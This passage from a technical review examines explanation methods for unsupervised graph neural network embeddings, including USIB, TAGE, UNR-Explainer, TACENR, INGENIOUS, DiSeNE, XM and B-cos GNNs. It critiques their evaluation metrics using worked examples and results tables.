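| First coordinate after a 45-degree rotation | −0.71 | −1.41 | 0.71 | B |

Deleting A doubles the embedding's length without changing its direction, so the cosine similarity between the original and new embeddings is still 1. Deleting B changes only the direction. Measuring the change in a single coordinate is risky because rotating the embeddings reverses the ranking, as the last two rows show.

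The surrounding nodes can matter too. Suppose two other nodes have embeddings (3, 5) and (5, 3), which neither deletion changes. The nearest neighbour of (3, 4) is (3, 5). Deleting A moves (3, 4) to (6, 8), but (3, 5) is still the nearest, at a distance of 4.24 compared with 5.10 for (5, 3). Deleting B makes (5, 3) the nearest instead. Someone who uses the embeddings to find similar nodes would therefore care only about B, even when measuring similarity by Euclidean distance.

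All of these rankings are valid, and the sensible choice depends on how people use the embeddings. If a contrastive loss scales the embeddings to length one, as Scafarto and colleagues' does, length carries no information and cosine similarity is the natural measure. K-means clustering uses Euclidean distances, so edge A could determine which cluster the node is assigned to.

The number used as the target also limits which methods work. The squared distance between an embedding and its original value is zero on the full graph and can't go lower, so all its gradients there are zero. Cosine similarity to the original is at its maximum there, so its gradients are zero too. With either target, plain gradients would score every edge zero, however much the embedding depended on it. Zheng and colleagues used the embedding's length as the target when they ran three gradient-based methods on graph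 embeddings to compare with their own. That avoids the zero gradients but misses any input that, like edge B, changes only the embedding's direction.

### Finding a subgraph that preserves the information

Zheng and colleagues' own method, the Unsupervised Subgraph Information Bottleneck (USIB), avoids choosing a distance. For a graph $G$ with embedding $Z$, it looks for a subgraph $S$ that maximises

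$$I(Z; S) - \beta\, I(G; S)$$

where $I$ is mutual information. The first term rewards a subgraph that is informative about the embedding. On its own it would always permit the useless answer $S = G$, since no subgraph can tell more about the embedding than the whole graph. The second term therefore penalises how much of the graph the subgraph retains, and $\beta$ sets the balance.

Neither term is practical to compute exactly. For the first, USIB trains a network to distinguish matching subgraph-embedding pairs from mismatched ones, which gives a lower bound on the mutual information. For the second, it assumes that each edge enters the subgraph independently with its own probability and uses the uncertainty of those choices as an upper bound. Another network produces the edge probabilities, and both networks train together on many graphs. USIB outputs a weight for each edge, and the edges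 with the largest weights form the explanation.

This objective takes only finished embeddings from the network being explained. USIB trains two new networks and never runs the original one on a subgraph during training. A subgraph can therefore score well just because it is correlated with the part that the original network uses. If every molecule with a certain ring also had a certain side group, either the ring or the side group would predict an embedding that depended only on the ring.

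Zheng and colleagues did run the original network on the subgraphs in their evaluation. They kept between 10% and 90% of each graph's edges, embedded the remaining subgraphs, and trained a classifier on the new embeddings. The table shows the classifier's average accuracy (%) across these proportions for embeddings from InfoGraph, an unsupervised method. PGExplainer trains one network to produce edge masks for all inputs, and here it had access to class labels. BA3 contains artificial graphs, each with a house, a cycle or a grid.

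| Dataset | USIB | Best gradient-based method | PGExplainer (with labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 69.6 | 68.9 | 69.3 |
| NCI1 | 56.7 | 54.8 | 59.9 |
| Proteins | 64.5 | 63.3 | 65.5 |
| BA3 | 92.6 | 80.6 | 90.0 |

On the three real datasets, USIB leads the gradient-based methods by one or two points, about as much as results vary between runs. Its lead is clear on BA3, but even there its five top-ranked edges covered only 27% of the shape on average, against 19% for the best gradient-based method. Five edges can't cover all of a house shape, which has six.

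Classification accuracy depends on the embeddings as well as the explainer. Zheng and colleagues proved that if an embedding contains everything the graph reveals about a label and nothing else, a subgraph is exactly as informative about the embedding as about the label. With poorer embeddings, the two can differ. Accuracy on the subgraphs rose with the accuracy of the original embeddings, so a low score may reflect a weak embedding instead of a bad explanation. In a few BA3 graphs they drew, USIB highlighted the random part of the graph when InfoGraph was untrained and the houses after training. This is encouraging because an explainer that ignored the network would have highlighted the same part both times.

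*Task-Agnostic Graph Explanations* explains chosen coordinates. Its method, TAGE, takes a condition vector $p$ with one entry per coordinate, which determines how much each coordinate counts. TAGE trains an explainer $T$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_p\, I\big(p \otimes E(G);\; p \otimes E(T(p, G))\big)$$

where $E$ is the embedding network and $\otimes$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. In words, the embedding of the selected subgraph should share as much information as possible with the original embedding on the coordinates that count. Unlike USIB, TAGE runs the original network on the subgraph. During training it draws $p$ at random, mostly with a few large entries. Afterwards, a user who has no downstream task can set one entry to 1 and the rest to 0 to explain a single coordinate. With a downstream classifier, TAGE computes the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect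 to the embedding and keeps the positive entries.

*Task-Agnostic Graph Explanations* measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell after removing the edges that an explainer selected. For BACE, a task about molecules that block an enzyme, the fall was 0.38 for TAGE and 0.25 for a PGExplainer trained on that task. PGExplainers trained on three other molecule tasks achieved at most 0.03 on BACE. The results varied greatly between molecules, with a standard deviation of 0.29 for TAGE. Transfer worked better on data from an online shop, where a PGExplainer trained to explain predictions about buyers scored 0.55 on sellers, compared with 0.32 for one trained on sellers and 0.65 for TAGE. For 121 protein tasks, the estimated total time was 28 days for GNNExplainer, 10.7 for PGExplainer and 0.83 for TAGE.

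All these scores pass through a classifier, so they don't test the explanations of single coordinates. Discarding negative gradients can also mislead. Suppose a classifier gives the class of the earlier embedding (3, 4) the probability $\sigma(z_2 - z_1)$, which is 0.73. Deleting A raises the probability to 0.88, while deleting B lowers it to 0.27 and changes the predicted class. The gradient is positive only for $z_2$, so TAGE's condition vector would leave out $z_1$. Deleting A changes $z_2$ by 4 and deleting B changes it by only 1, so an explanation of $z_2$ alone would tend to favour A, the wrong edge.

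TAGE's drawings of molecules show mostly connected groups of atoms, whereas Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that USIB treats edges independently and ignores substructures. *Score-Based Explainability for Graph Representations* (Hajiramezanali, 2024) presents grXAI, a wrapper that extends existing explainers from labels to graph embeddings. It returns connected subgraphs, which are easier for people to interpret.

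### Explaining neighbours, clusters and pairs

An embedding's position relative to other embeddings is often what people use, for example to recommend products or predict links. Kang, Han and Park (2024), in *UNR-Explainer*, built their method on this. They started from counterfactual explanations, which for a label are small changes to the input that change the predicted class. An embedding has no class boundary to cross, and deleting almost any edge changes it a little, so nearly every edge would qualify. Kang and colleagues therefore count a change only if it alters the node's $k$ nearest neighbours:

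$$\text{Importance} = \frac{|N_k(v) \setminus N_k'(v)|}{k}$$

$N_k(v)$ and $N_k'(v)$ are the sets of nearest neighbours before and after the change. If three of five neighbours drop out, the importance is 0.6. In the example with edges A and B, where $k$ was 1, A's importance is 0 and B's is 1.

UNR-Explainer builds candidate subgraphs outwards from the node being explained, weakens their edges, recomputes the embeddings and records each subgraph's importance. A Monte Carlo tree search chooses the candidates, mostly trying extensions that have scored well but also some it has rarely tried. Kang and colleagues proved that the standard selection rule never ranks stepping back to the previous node above moving on, so the search tends to follow long paths and miss edges close to the node being explained. They added random restarts at that node to correct this. The search stops when all $k$ neighbours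 have changed or it runs out of attempts, and it returns the smallest of the subgraphs with the highest importance.

Wizwand's benchmark results page *Unsupervised Counterfactual Explanation on Cora* (2026) lists an average importance of 96% for UNR-Explainer and 48% for TAGE. The comparison favours UNR-Explainer because its search maximises importance directly and TAGE's training doesn't. Importance also depends on how crowded the embedding space is. In a dense cluster, a tiny movement can replace all of a node's neighbours, while an isolated node can move a long way and keep the same ones. And because Kang and colleagues recompute every embedding, a node's list of neighbours can change because a neighbour moved, even if the node itself hardly did.

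Oracle's *Explaining a Prediction for an Unsupervised GraphWise Model* describes an explainer that works much like GNNExplainer but computes its loss with k-means clustering on a random sample of nodes. It returns a score for each node and each attribute. The user chooses the number of clusters, ideally the number of groups in the graph, and a different choice changes the quantity being explained. Oracle scales the attribute scores so that the largest is always 1, which makes at least one attribute look fully important even if none has much effect. The scaling also means that attribute scores can't be compared between nodes. The documentation describes what the scores should look like on a graph of separate communities but gives no measurements.

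Daza and colleagues explained the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two chosen nodes. The similarity can rise or fall with small changes to almost any nearby edge, so they argued that a mask is unsuitable because it only separates relevant from irrelevant edges. They compared GNNExplainer with plain and integrated gradients on 1,000 random pairs of nodes per graph. For each pair, they weighted the edges by their scores and recomputed the similarity twice, first using only the edges above a threshold (0.5 for GNNExplainer and 0 for gradients) and then only those below it. If the scores are informative, the edges above the threshold should raise the similarity and those below should lower it.

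The table shows the average changes for three of the settings. The overlap measures how often the two interventions change the similarity in the same direction. It is 0 if one always raises the similarity and the other always lowers it, and 1 if both raise it equally often and lower it equally often. GAE is a graph autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct the edges. The nodes of the Actor graph are actors who appear on the same Wikipedia pages.

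| Embeddings | Explainer | Edges above threshold | Edges below threshold | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAE, Cora | GNNExplainer | +0.133 | +0.019 | 0.451 |
| GAE, Cora | Gradients | +0.118 | −0.076 | 0.033 |
| GAE, Cora | Integrated gradients | +0.279 | −0.067 | 0.013 |
| GAE, PubMed | GNNExplainer | +0.136 | +0.202 | 0.532 |
| GAE, PubMed | Gradients | +0.236 | −0.064 | 0.141 |
| GAE, PubMed | Integrated gradients | +0.443 | −0.144 | 0.011 |
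| DGI, Actor | GNNExplainer | −0.009 | 0.000 | 0.552 |
| DGI, Actor | Gradients | −0.009 | −0.012 | 0.511 |
| DGI, Actor | Integrated gradients | −0.087 | −0.373 | 0.491 |

On PubMed, the edges that GNNExplainer marked as irrelevant raised the similarity more than those it marked as relevant. Gradients gave the expected results in nearly every setting. Daza and colleagues write that edges above the threshold always raised the similarity, but their figures for DGI on Actor contradict this. For GAE embeddings, the pattern for integrated gradients held even when they discarded up to 90% of the selected edges, so explanations with few edges were enough.

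One example is the similarity of 0.705 between *Lilium* and *Dendrobium*, two genera of flowering plants in a graph of facts from Wikipedia. Integrated gradients gave the highest scores to the edges that link the two genera to "Plant" and "Flowering plant". GNNExplainer selected a few edges, none of which connected to either genus.

This is probably the best evidence that an explainer designed for labels can work on unsupervised embeddings, because the test changes the graph and reruns the network. But the test covers only edges, and explaining one pair of nodes doesn't describe a node's whole embedding, since each node in Cora can be paired with over 2,700 others.

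### TACENR

TACENR, which Papanikou and Pitoura published in April 2026, explains a node's similarity to many other nodes at once. It also reports structural properties, such as the number of triangles, which a list of edge scores can't express. For a node $v$ it works as follows:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between $v$'s embedding and every other node's.
2. Select the most similar nodes and the least similar ones. Together they form the set $S_v$.
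3. Describe each selected node $u$ by its attributes, its structural properties and, optionally, its closeness to $v$ in the graph. Call this list $h_{v,u}$.
4. Fit a linear model $g$ that predicts the similarities from these descriptions, by minimising
$$\sum_{u \in S_v} \mathcal{L}\big(\text{sim}(z_v, z_u),\, g(h_{v,u})\big)$$
5. Read the importance of each property from its coefficient in $g$.

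The paper's formula for $h_{v,u}$ contains $v$'s own attributes and structural properties. These would be the same for every $u$, so a regression could learn nothing from them. Papanikou and Pitoura write that the method captures "how feature differences between nodes translate into similarities", which suggests that the fit instead uses $u$'s values or their differences from $v$'s.

For unsupervised embeddings, step 2 uses a cosine similarity that gives more weight to coordinates that vary more across the graph. This improved the fit in many cases, for example reducing the squared error by 9.6% for a GCN on Cora. Because the weights apply to individual coordinates, rotating the embeddings could change which nodes TACENR selects. The best mix for these embeddings was usually 20% similar and 80% dissimilar nodes. Papanikou and Pitoura suggest that similar nodes alone vary too little for the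 model to learn from.

They explained embeddings from node2vec, role2vec (which is designed to capture nodes' structural roles) and three GNNs trained as autoencoders. The default structural properties were degree, the neighbours' average degree, number of triangles, clustering, the neighbours' average clustering, and the spread of a node's personalised PageRank scores. These scores measure how often a random walk that keeps returning to the node visits each of the other nodes.

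On BA-Shapes, the explanations separated house nodes from the rest for all five methods. Degree, triangles and the neighbours' clustering dominated for house nodes, and the PageRank spread for nodes in the random part. The differences between methods were plausible. For example, degree and triangles ranked highest for role2vec, and degree-related properties for GAT. The explanations were very similar for the three positions within a house, so TACENR showed little about what distinguishes the top of a house from the bottom.

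On Cora, the highest-ranked properties were degree, the PageRank spread and several words. Papanikou and Pitoura then added a closeness measure, $1/(1 + \text{dist}(v,u))$, where dist is the number of edges on the shortest path. It became one of the most important properties for every method, and the error fell slightly. On BA-Shapes, counts of four-node cycles and cliques also became prominent once they were added. TACENR can rank only the properties it is given, a limitation it shares with probes.

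PPI, a network of interacting proteins, is much denser, with an average of 31 neighbours and 177 triangles per node. Papanikou and Pitoura report that the embeddings there rely heavily on node attributes. That can't be true of node2vec, which they also ran on PPI and which never receives attributes. For the GNNs, the linear model fitted badly:

| Embeddings | Mean absolute error, Cora | Mean absolute error, PPI |
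|---|---|---|
| node2vec | 0.148 | 0.362 |
| role2vec | 0.168 | 0.176 |
| GCN | 0.187 | 0.409 |
| GAT | 0.163 | 0.670 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.198 | 0.458 |

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, so an average error of 0.67 is very large. When a model predicts similarity this poorly, its coefficients are weak evidence of where the similarity comes from. Another table in the paper gives a smaller error for GAT on PPI, 0.49, but that is still three times the error on Cora.

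### Correlation without intervention

TACENR never changes an input and reruns the network, so even a better fit wouldn't show that the network uses the properties with large coefficients. Suppose node2vec gives a paper an embedding whose similarity is 0.9 to those of two papers in the same citation cluster and 0.1 to those of two distant papers. Only the two nearby papers contain the word "protein". A linear model with this word as its only input fits these similarities perfectly, with a coefficient of 0.8. But deleting the word from every paper wouldn't change any of the embeddings, because node2vec doesn't use words.

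Adding more properties doesn't necessarily fix this. If the model also has a closeness measure that is 1 for the nearby papers and 0 for the distant ones, any two coefficients that add up to 0.8 fit equally well. The problem is worse on Cora. In the experiments on the mix of similar and dissimilar nodes, each linear model had more than 1,400 coefficients but was fitted to 10% of the graph, or roughly 250 nodes. That is too few nodes to determine all the coefficients, so the importance of a particular word depends partly on which of the equally good fits the software returns. Papanikou and Pitoura also tried lasso and ridge regression, which resolve such ties by penalising large coefficients in different ways. The errors were often close to those of the plain linear model, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer one set of coefficients.

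Papanikou and Pitoura ran deletion tests only on a version of TACENR that explains networks trained with labels and uses attributes alone. They removed attributes in order of importance and measured the average drop in the predicted class's probability. TACENR's ranking was among the best in most cases, but for GAT on PPI, no method clearly beat a random order over the first few removals. In another test, they added ten random attributes to each node of the citation graphs, retrained the networks and counted how often the explanations included those attributes. Explanations from TACENR and a method called COMPINEX included them least often. These results support the attribute rankings for supervised networks, but the tests didn't cover the unsupervised embeddings or any structural property.

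For attributes, the missing test is straightforward. Remove the $k$ highest-ranked attributes, rerun the frozen GNN to get a new embedding $z^{(k)}$, and average the movement over the first $K$ removals:

$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big(1 - \cos\big(z, z^{(k)}\big)\Big)$$

A good ranking should give a clearly higher value than a random one. Cosine similarity suits TACENR because it is what the linear model predicts.

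Structural properties, such as a node's degree, are harder to test because they can't be removed on their own. Removing an edge lowers the degree, but it may also break triangles and change PageRank scores. Swapping edges can separate some of these effects. For example, replacing the edges A–B and C–D with A–D and C–B leaves all four degrees unchanged but can create or destroy triangles. If the embeddings changed substantially after such swaps, degree alone couldn't explain them.

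## Models designed to produce interpretable embeddings

One can build a network whose embeddings come with an explanation, instead of explaining a finished network. Rudin (2018) makes the usual case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that trying to explain opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practices, so designers should make models interpretable from the start. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that for high-stakes decisions one should always aim for an interpretable model that is as accurate as the opaque one, and that most people never try. Scafarto and colleagues cite Rudin when they argue that USIB, as a post hoc method, can't guarantee faithful explanations.

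*The Secrets of Machine Learning* describes an interpretable model as one that provides the reasoning behind each prediction. The GNN designs meet this description only in part. INGENIOUS shows which edges its GNN relies on, but how the GNN uses them is as hard to follow as in any other GNN.

### Selecting edges

INGENIOUS builds on contrastive training, which needs altered copies of each graph. If a network learns which edges it can drop from these copies without losing what distinguishes the graph, the edges it keeps can serve as an explanation. During training, INGENIOUS processes each graph as follows:

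1. A three-layer GIN, the encoder, computes an embedding for every node of the full graph.
2. For each edge, a small neural network called the edge selector takes the embeddings of the two end nodes and outputs a probability $p_{uv}$ of keeping the edge.
3. Random noise turns each probability into a weight $w_{uv}$ between 0 and 1. Doing this twice gives two views of the graph.
4. Replacing each weight $w_{uv}$ in one of these views with $1 - w_{uv}$ gives a "negative" view, which emphasises the edges that the selector tends to drop.
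5. The same GIN embeds all three views, multiplying each message by the weight of its edge.

The noise in step 3 comes from a number $\alpha$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1:

$$w_{uv} = \sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_{uv}}{1-p_{uv}} + \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\Big)$$

For an edge with $p_{uv} = 0.9$, the weight is 0.9 if $\alpha$ is 0.5, 0.5 if $\alpha$ is 0.1, and 0.08 if $\alpha$ is 0.01. Because the weights vary smoothly with the probabilities, gradient descent can train the selector. After training, INGENIOUS drops the noise and uses $p_{uv}$ itself as the weight. The embedding of the weighted graph is the final embedding, and the weights are its explanation. For node embeddings, the selector scores nodes instead of edges, and an edge's weight is the product of its two nodes' weights.

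Training minimises the sum of four losses. The contrastive loss pulls the two ordinary views of a graph together and pushes different graphs apart. The negative loss pushes a graph's ordinary view away from its negative view. If $s$ is the similarity between these two embeddings, the formula works out to

$$\log\big(1 + 2\exp((s-1)/\beta)\big)$$

per graph. With $\beta = 0.07$, this is 1.10 when the two embeddings are identical, 0.39 when $s$ is 0.9 and almost zero when $s$ is 0.5. A selector that gave every edge a weight of 0.5 would make the two views identical, so this loss penalises indecision.

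The information loss, which comes from a supervised model called GSAT, averages

$$p\,\big(\log p - \log r\big) + (1-p)\,\big(\log(1-p) - \log(1-r)\big)$$

over all edges, where $p$ is short for $p_{uv}$. The target $r$ starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.7 during training. At 0.7, an edge that the selector is certain to keep costs 0.36, one that it is certain to drop costs 1.20, and one with a probability of 0.7 costs nothing. The loss discourages the selector from keeping everything, but on its own it would give every edge the same weight, which explains nothing.

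For the watchman loss, another network predicts the top eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian from the embedding. The Laplacian is a matrix computed from the edges, and its eigenvalues describe how well connected the graph is. Scafarto and colleagues added this loss, with a weight of 0.3, because training was sometimes unstable. The loss also affects what the embedding contains, because it trains the encoder to record connectivity. They leave it out for node embeddings, which don't need to describe the whole graph.

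### How faithful the selected edges are

To measure faithfulness, Scafarto and colleagues removed edges from highest to lowest weight and recorded how far the embedding moved from its original position. They scaled the distances so that removing all edges gives 1, then took the area under the curve. They repeated the test in the opposite order and called the difference between the two areas the faithfulness gap. Suppose removing a graph's three edges gives distances of 0.8, 0.9 and 1 from highest to lowest weight, and 0.1, 0.2 and 1 in the opposite order. The areas are 0.73 and 0.27, so the gap is 0.47. A ranking unrelated to the edges' effects would have a gap of about zero.

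The table compares INGENIOUS with AD-GCL and MEGA, two earlier unsupervised methods that also learn which edges to drop, and with GSAT, which trains on labels. Each BA2Motifs graph is a random graph with a five-node house or ring attached, Mutag contains molecules, and SPMotifs.5 contains artificial graphs with three classes of motif.

| Faithfulness gap | BA2Motifs | Mutag | SPMotifs.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
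| INGENIOUS | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| MEGA | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| AD-GCL | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| GSAT (with labels) | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| INGENIOUS without information loss | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| INGENIOUS without negative loss | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| INGENIOUS without watchman loss | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

INGENIOUS clearly outperforms the other unsupervised methods only on BA2Motifs. On Mutag, its result varied by 0.18 between runs, so it is level with MEGA, and on SPMotifs.5, MEGA is well ahead. Scafarto and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they claim that their model has "a clear advantage".

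The negative loss affects the gap most. Scafarto and colleagues report in their appendix that without it, the average edge weight on Mutag rose from 0.59 to 0.97. Removing the information loss lowered the average to 0.27 and slightly increased the gap on all three datasets. The lower average makes sense given the target of 0.7, which penalises low weights more than high ones.

A large gap also comes partly from the design. The deletion test keeps the weights on the remaining edges, so removing an edge with a weight near zero hardly changes the embedding. When INGENIOUS's edges are removed from BA2Motifs graphs in a random order, the area is 0.72. Removing the most important edges first raises it only to 0.86, while removing them last lowers it to 0.26. Mutag and SPMotifs.5 show the same pattern. Most of the gap therefore comes from low-weight edges having little effect, which the multiplication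 in step 5 nearly guarantees.

The test doesn't detect whether an edge influenced the weights of other edges, because Scafarto and colleagues held the weights fixed while they deleted edges. An edge with a weight of zero may still have had this influence, since the selector computes its weights from node embeddings of the full graph.

They also checked how often the selected edges belonged to the motif, using the AUC (0.5 for a random ranking). On BA2Motifs, INGENIOUS scored 0.96, compared with 0.46 for MEGA and 0.38 for AD-GCL, but it scored only 0.51 on SPMotifs.5. A linear classifier trained on the SPMotifs.5 embeddings was right only 36% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing, so the embeddings contained little usable information about the motif. The explanations could still be faithful, since a network can depend strongly on edges that are useless for the task.

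A low score against the motif can also be misleading. In one run on BA2Motifs, GSAT seemed to select only the triangle in each house and no edges in the rings. Those edges are enough to distinguish the two classes, but the selection scores poorly because it leaves out the rest of the motif.

INGENIOUS gave weaker results on node embeddings. On Cora, removing the most important edges first gave an area of 0.75, compared with 0.73 for a random order and 0.63 for removing the least important first. On Tree-cycle, an artificial graph with rings attached to a tree, the AUC for finding ring edges was 0.23, so INGENIOUS tended to rank them below the other edges.

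The comparison with AD-GCL and MEGA may not be quite fair, either. All three methods use one network for both full graphs and graphs with edges removed. The network's normalisation layers rescale their inputs with averages stored during training, and a single set of averages fits neither kind of graph well. Scafarto and colleagues stored separate averages for INGENIOUS but not for its competitors. In a small test on GSAT, separate averages greatly improved accuracy when most edges had low weights.

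### The missing answer on node attributes

The main experiments with INGENIOUS cover only edges. Every node keeps all of its attributes, even if all of its edges have a weight of zero. Scafarto and colleagues asked which input features GNNs focus on, and these include attributes, but they offer only an early experiment on those. They added a network that gives each attribute of each node a weight and multiplies the attribute by it. They then mixed random attributes into Mutag, equal to 20% of the real ones, and found that the random attributes received lower weights on average.

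This is a reasonable first check, but it doesn't show which real attributes the encoder uses or whether the encoder relies on them more than on edges. The method also can't capture the importance of a missing word, because an attribute of zero stays zero whatever its weight.

### Tying dimensions to subgraphs

Another approach is to give each coordinate of an embedding a meaning. Piaggesi, Panisson and Khosla (2024), in *Disentangled and Self-Explainable Node Representation Learning*, present DiSeNE, which ties each coordinate to a part of the graph. It starts from a random-walk loss like the one Hamilton and colleagues used. The model predicts an edge between $u$ and $v$ with probability $\sigma\big(\sum_d h_d(u)h_d(v)\big)$, so each coordinate $d$ adds its own product to the sum. The contribution of coordinate $d$ to an edge is that product minus $m_d$, the product's average over all edges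 in the graph:

$$\phi_d(u,v) = h_d(u)h_d(v) - m_d$$

The edges with positive contributions form the subgraph that explains coordinate $d$. If a graph has four edges with products 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, so the subgraph consists of the first two edges.

Nothing so far would stop all the coordinates from having the same subgraph. DiSeNE therefore adds up each node's contributions within the subgraph of coordinate $d$, which gives a list $F_d$ of how strongly each node belongs to it. The full loss is

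$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{walk}} + \sum_{d \neq l}\cos(F_d, F_l) + \lambda\Big(1 - \frac{H}{\log K}\Big)$$

where $K$ is the number of coordinates. The middle term penalises coordinates whose subgraphs share nodes. $H$ is an entropy that is highest when all coordinates have the same total value across the graph, so the last term discourages coordinates that are zero everywhere. Rotating the embeddings leaves the random-walk loss unchanged but generally changes the other two terms, and this is what gives the individual axes a meaning.

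Piaggesi and colleagues tested a GNN version with one graph-convolution layer and a version with one fully connected layer, which passes no messages. They used F1 to measure how well each coordinate's subgraph matched the most similar community in the graph. The table also gives link-prediction accuracy, measured as the area under the precision-recall curve. DINE re-encodes finished embeddings to make their coordinates easier to interpret.

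| Method | Community match, Cora | Community match, PPI | Link prediction, Cora | Link prediction, PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph autoencoder | 0.299 | 0.263 | 0.911 | 0.916 |
| Graph autoencoder + DINE | 0.569 | 0.484 | 0.926 | 0.919 |
| DeepWalk + DINE | 0.511 | 0.569 | 0.896 | 0.817 |
| DiSeNE, fully connected | 0.822 | 0.484 | 0.856 | 0.884 |
| DiSeNE, graph convolution | 0.834 | 0.515 | 0.885 | 0.913 |

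The fairest comparison is between the graph autoencoder and the convolutional DiSeNE, since both have one convolution layer and a random-walk loss. DiSeNE's coordinates match communities far better, but its link prediction score is 0.026 lower on Cora and up to 0.003 lower on PPI and two other graphs. In node classification, DiSeNE matched the autoencoder on two of four protein datasets and scored 0.011 and 0.021 lower on the other two.

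Named coordinates also help explain models trained on the embeddings. Piaggesi and colleagues trained a logistic regression to recognise nodes in artificial graphs that belonged to cliques, which are groups of fully connected nodes. They used Shapley values to score the importance of each coordinate and looked up the subgraph it corresponded to. On one set of graphs, the subgraphs of the important coordinates matched the right clique with a score of 0.82, compared with 0.35 for the best competing method.

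But the subgraph shows which edges a coordinate helps to predict, and these may not be the edges that produced it. With one convolution layer, a node's embedding depends on little beyond the node and its neighbours, while a coordinate's subgraph can extend across a much larger community. Distant edges in that community influenced the weights during training, but deleting one from the trained model's input wouldn't change the node's embedding. Piaggesi and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations may include structures outside the GNN's computation graph. They also replaced the node attributes with an identifier for each node, so their results don't show how a GNN would use real attributes.

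Serra, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting node embedding with text-labeled graphs*, distinguish between explaining what a vector means and explaining why a model produced it. Their model, iGNN, provides only the first kind of explanation. It learns a vector for each user and each product on a shopping site, and can compute a list of likely words from any vector. For one node in the baby-products data, these words included "stroller", "toy" and "safe". Despite its name, iGNN doesn't pass messages between nodes, and it trains on product ratings as well as review texts, so it isn't unsupervised. Its rating predictions had the lowest or joint lowest error in nine of twelve product categories.

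### Tying dimensions to graph features

Shafi, Chatterjee and Eliassi-Rad (2024), in *Generating Human Understandable Explanations for Node Embeddings*, try to relate coordinates to seven structural properties that people already understand, including degree, clustering and the average degree of a node's neighbours. For a node with embedding $y$ and properties $f$, each scaled between 0 and 1, they compute an "Explain matrix"

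$$E = \frac{y f^\top}{\lVert y \rVert \lVert f \rVert}$$

with one row per coordinate and one column per property. Their framework, XM, adds two terms to the loss of an existing embedding method. One makes the columns of $E$ sparse, so that few coordinates represent each property. The other makes the rows orthogonal, so that different coordinates represent different properties.

The formula has a serious weakness. Take a node with $y = (0.8, 0.6)$, a degree of 1 and a clustering of 0.2 after scaling:

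| | Degree | Clustering |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Second coordinate | 0.59 | 0.12 |

Each row is a multiple of $f$, so both coordinates appear to depend five times as much on degree as on clustering. The same would be true of any other embedding of this node, even a random one. Showing that a coordinate tracks degree requires comparing many nodes to see whether the coordinate and degree rise and fall together.

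This affects the paper's example of a karate club's friendship network. The matrices for the instructor and the president, who have the most friends, highlight degree and the matrix for an ordinary member doesn't, but this difference would appear whatever the embeddings contained.

The added losses have a similar problem. The orthogonality term for coordinates $i$ and $j$ reduces to $|y_i y_j| / \lVert y \rVert^2$, because the properties cancel out. This term is zero for every pair only if the embedding has a single nonzero coordinate. Shafi and colleagues also rescale the matrix to values between 0 and 1, which could make the term depend on the properties again. Still, XM may mostly make embeddings sparser without tying them to degree or clustering.

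They measure the quality of explanations with the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. On a network of emails, XM lowered it from about 8 to 1.6 for SDNE. They interpret this to mean that approximating the explanation takes two simple (rank-one) matrices instead of eight. But $E$ has rank one, and rescaling can raise its rank to two at most, so the lower norm more likely means that the entries became smaller.

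Shafi and colleagues applied XM to two methods that don't pass messages, SDNE and LINE, and two that train a GNN, DGI and GMI. On average, link prediction AUC stayed within 2% of that of the original methods. The researchers gave the GNNs the seven properties as inputs instead of the datasets' own attributes, so these experiments can't show which of those attributes a GNN relies on.

Papanikou and Pitoura object that methods of this kind explain individual dimensions, not the whole representation. This objection matters less for DiSeNE than for an ordinary embedding, because DiSeNE's training gives its dimensions a meaning. But a person who wants to understand a node still has to combine up to 128 dimensions.

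### Writing the embedding as a sum over its inputs

Individual attributes do receive scores in a design that Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, published in May 2026. They replace the usual combination of weight matrix and ReLU with a B-cos transform, which researchers first developed for images. For an input $x$ and a weight vector $\hat{w}$ of length one, its output is

$$|\cos(x, \hat{w})|^{B-1}\; \hat{w}^\top x$$

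With $B = 1$, this is an ordinary linear function. With $B = 2$, the setting used in the main experiments, the output is large only when $x$ points in nearly the same direction as $\hat{w}$. One can treat the cosine factor as part of the weights, so for each input the output is a weighted sum of the input's entries.

Groß and colleagues prove that this property survives message passing if the network adds up its neighbours' vectors. The embedding of node $i$ is then

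$$z_i = W_i(X, A)\, x$$

where $x$ contains all the attributes of all the nodes. The matrix $W_i$ depends on the graph, but once the graph is fixed, each attribute of each node makes a definite contribution to each coordinate, and the contributions add up exactly to the embedding.

For example, if paper A contains "graph" and its neighbour B contains "protein", adding their attributes gives (1, 1). With $\hat{w} = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $B = 2$, the cosine is 0.990 and the output is 0.990 × 1.4 = 1.386. "Graph" in A contributes 0.792 of this, and "protein" in B contributes 0.594.

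These contributions are exact, but they don't predict what happens when an input changes. Without "protein" in B, the sum is (1, 0), the cosine falls to 0.8 and the output is 0.64. The output drops by 0.746, more than the word's contribution of 0.594, because removing the word also lowers the weight on "graph". Deleting the edge between A and B would have the same effect, yet the edge receives no score. An absent word always contributes zero, even when its absence affects the output. For images, Groß and colleagues work around this by giving each node both its brightness $s$ and its darkness $1 - s$.

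They acknowledge that a ReLU network also has such a decomposition, but argue that theirs is more meaningful because training forces the weights to align with the inputs that matter. Their experiments support this on three datasets where the relevant nodes are known. They selected as many top-scoring nodes as the correct explanation contains, then divided the number of nodes in both sets by the number in either set. If four of five selected nodes were correct, the score would be 0.67.

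| Method | BA-2Motif | Di-halo-benzene | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos GNN | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| GSAT | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
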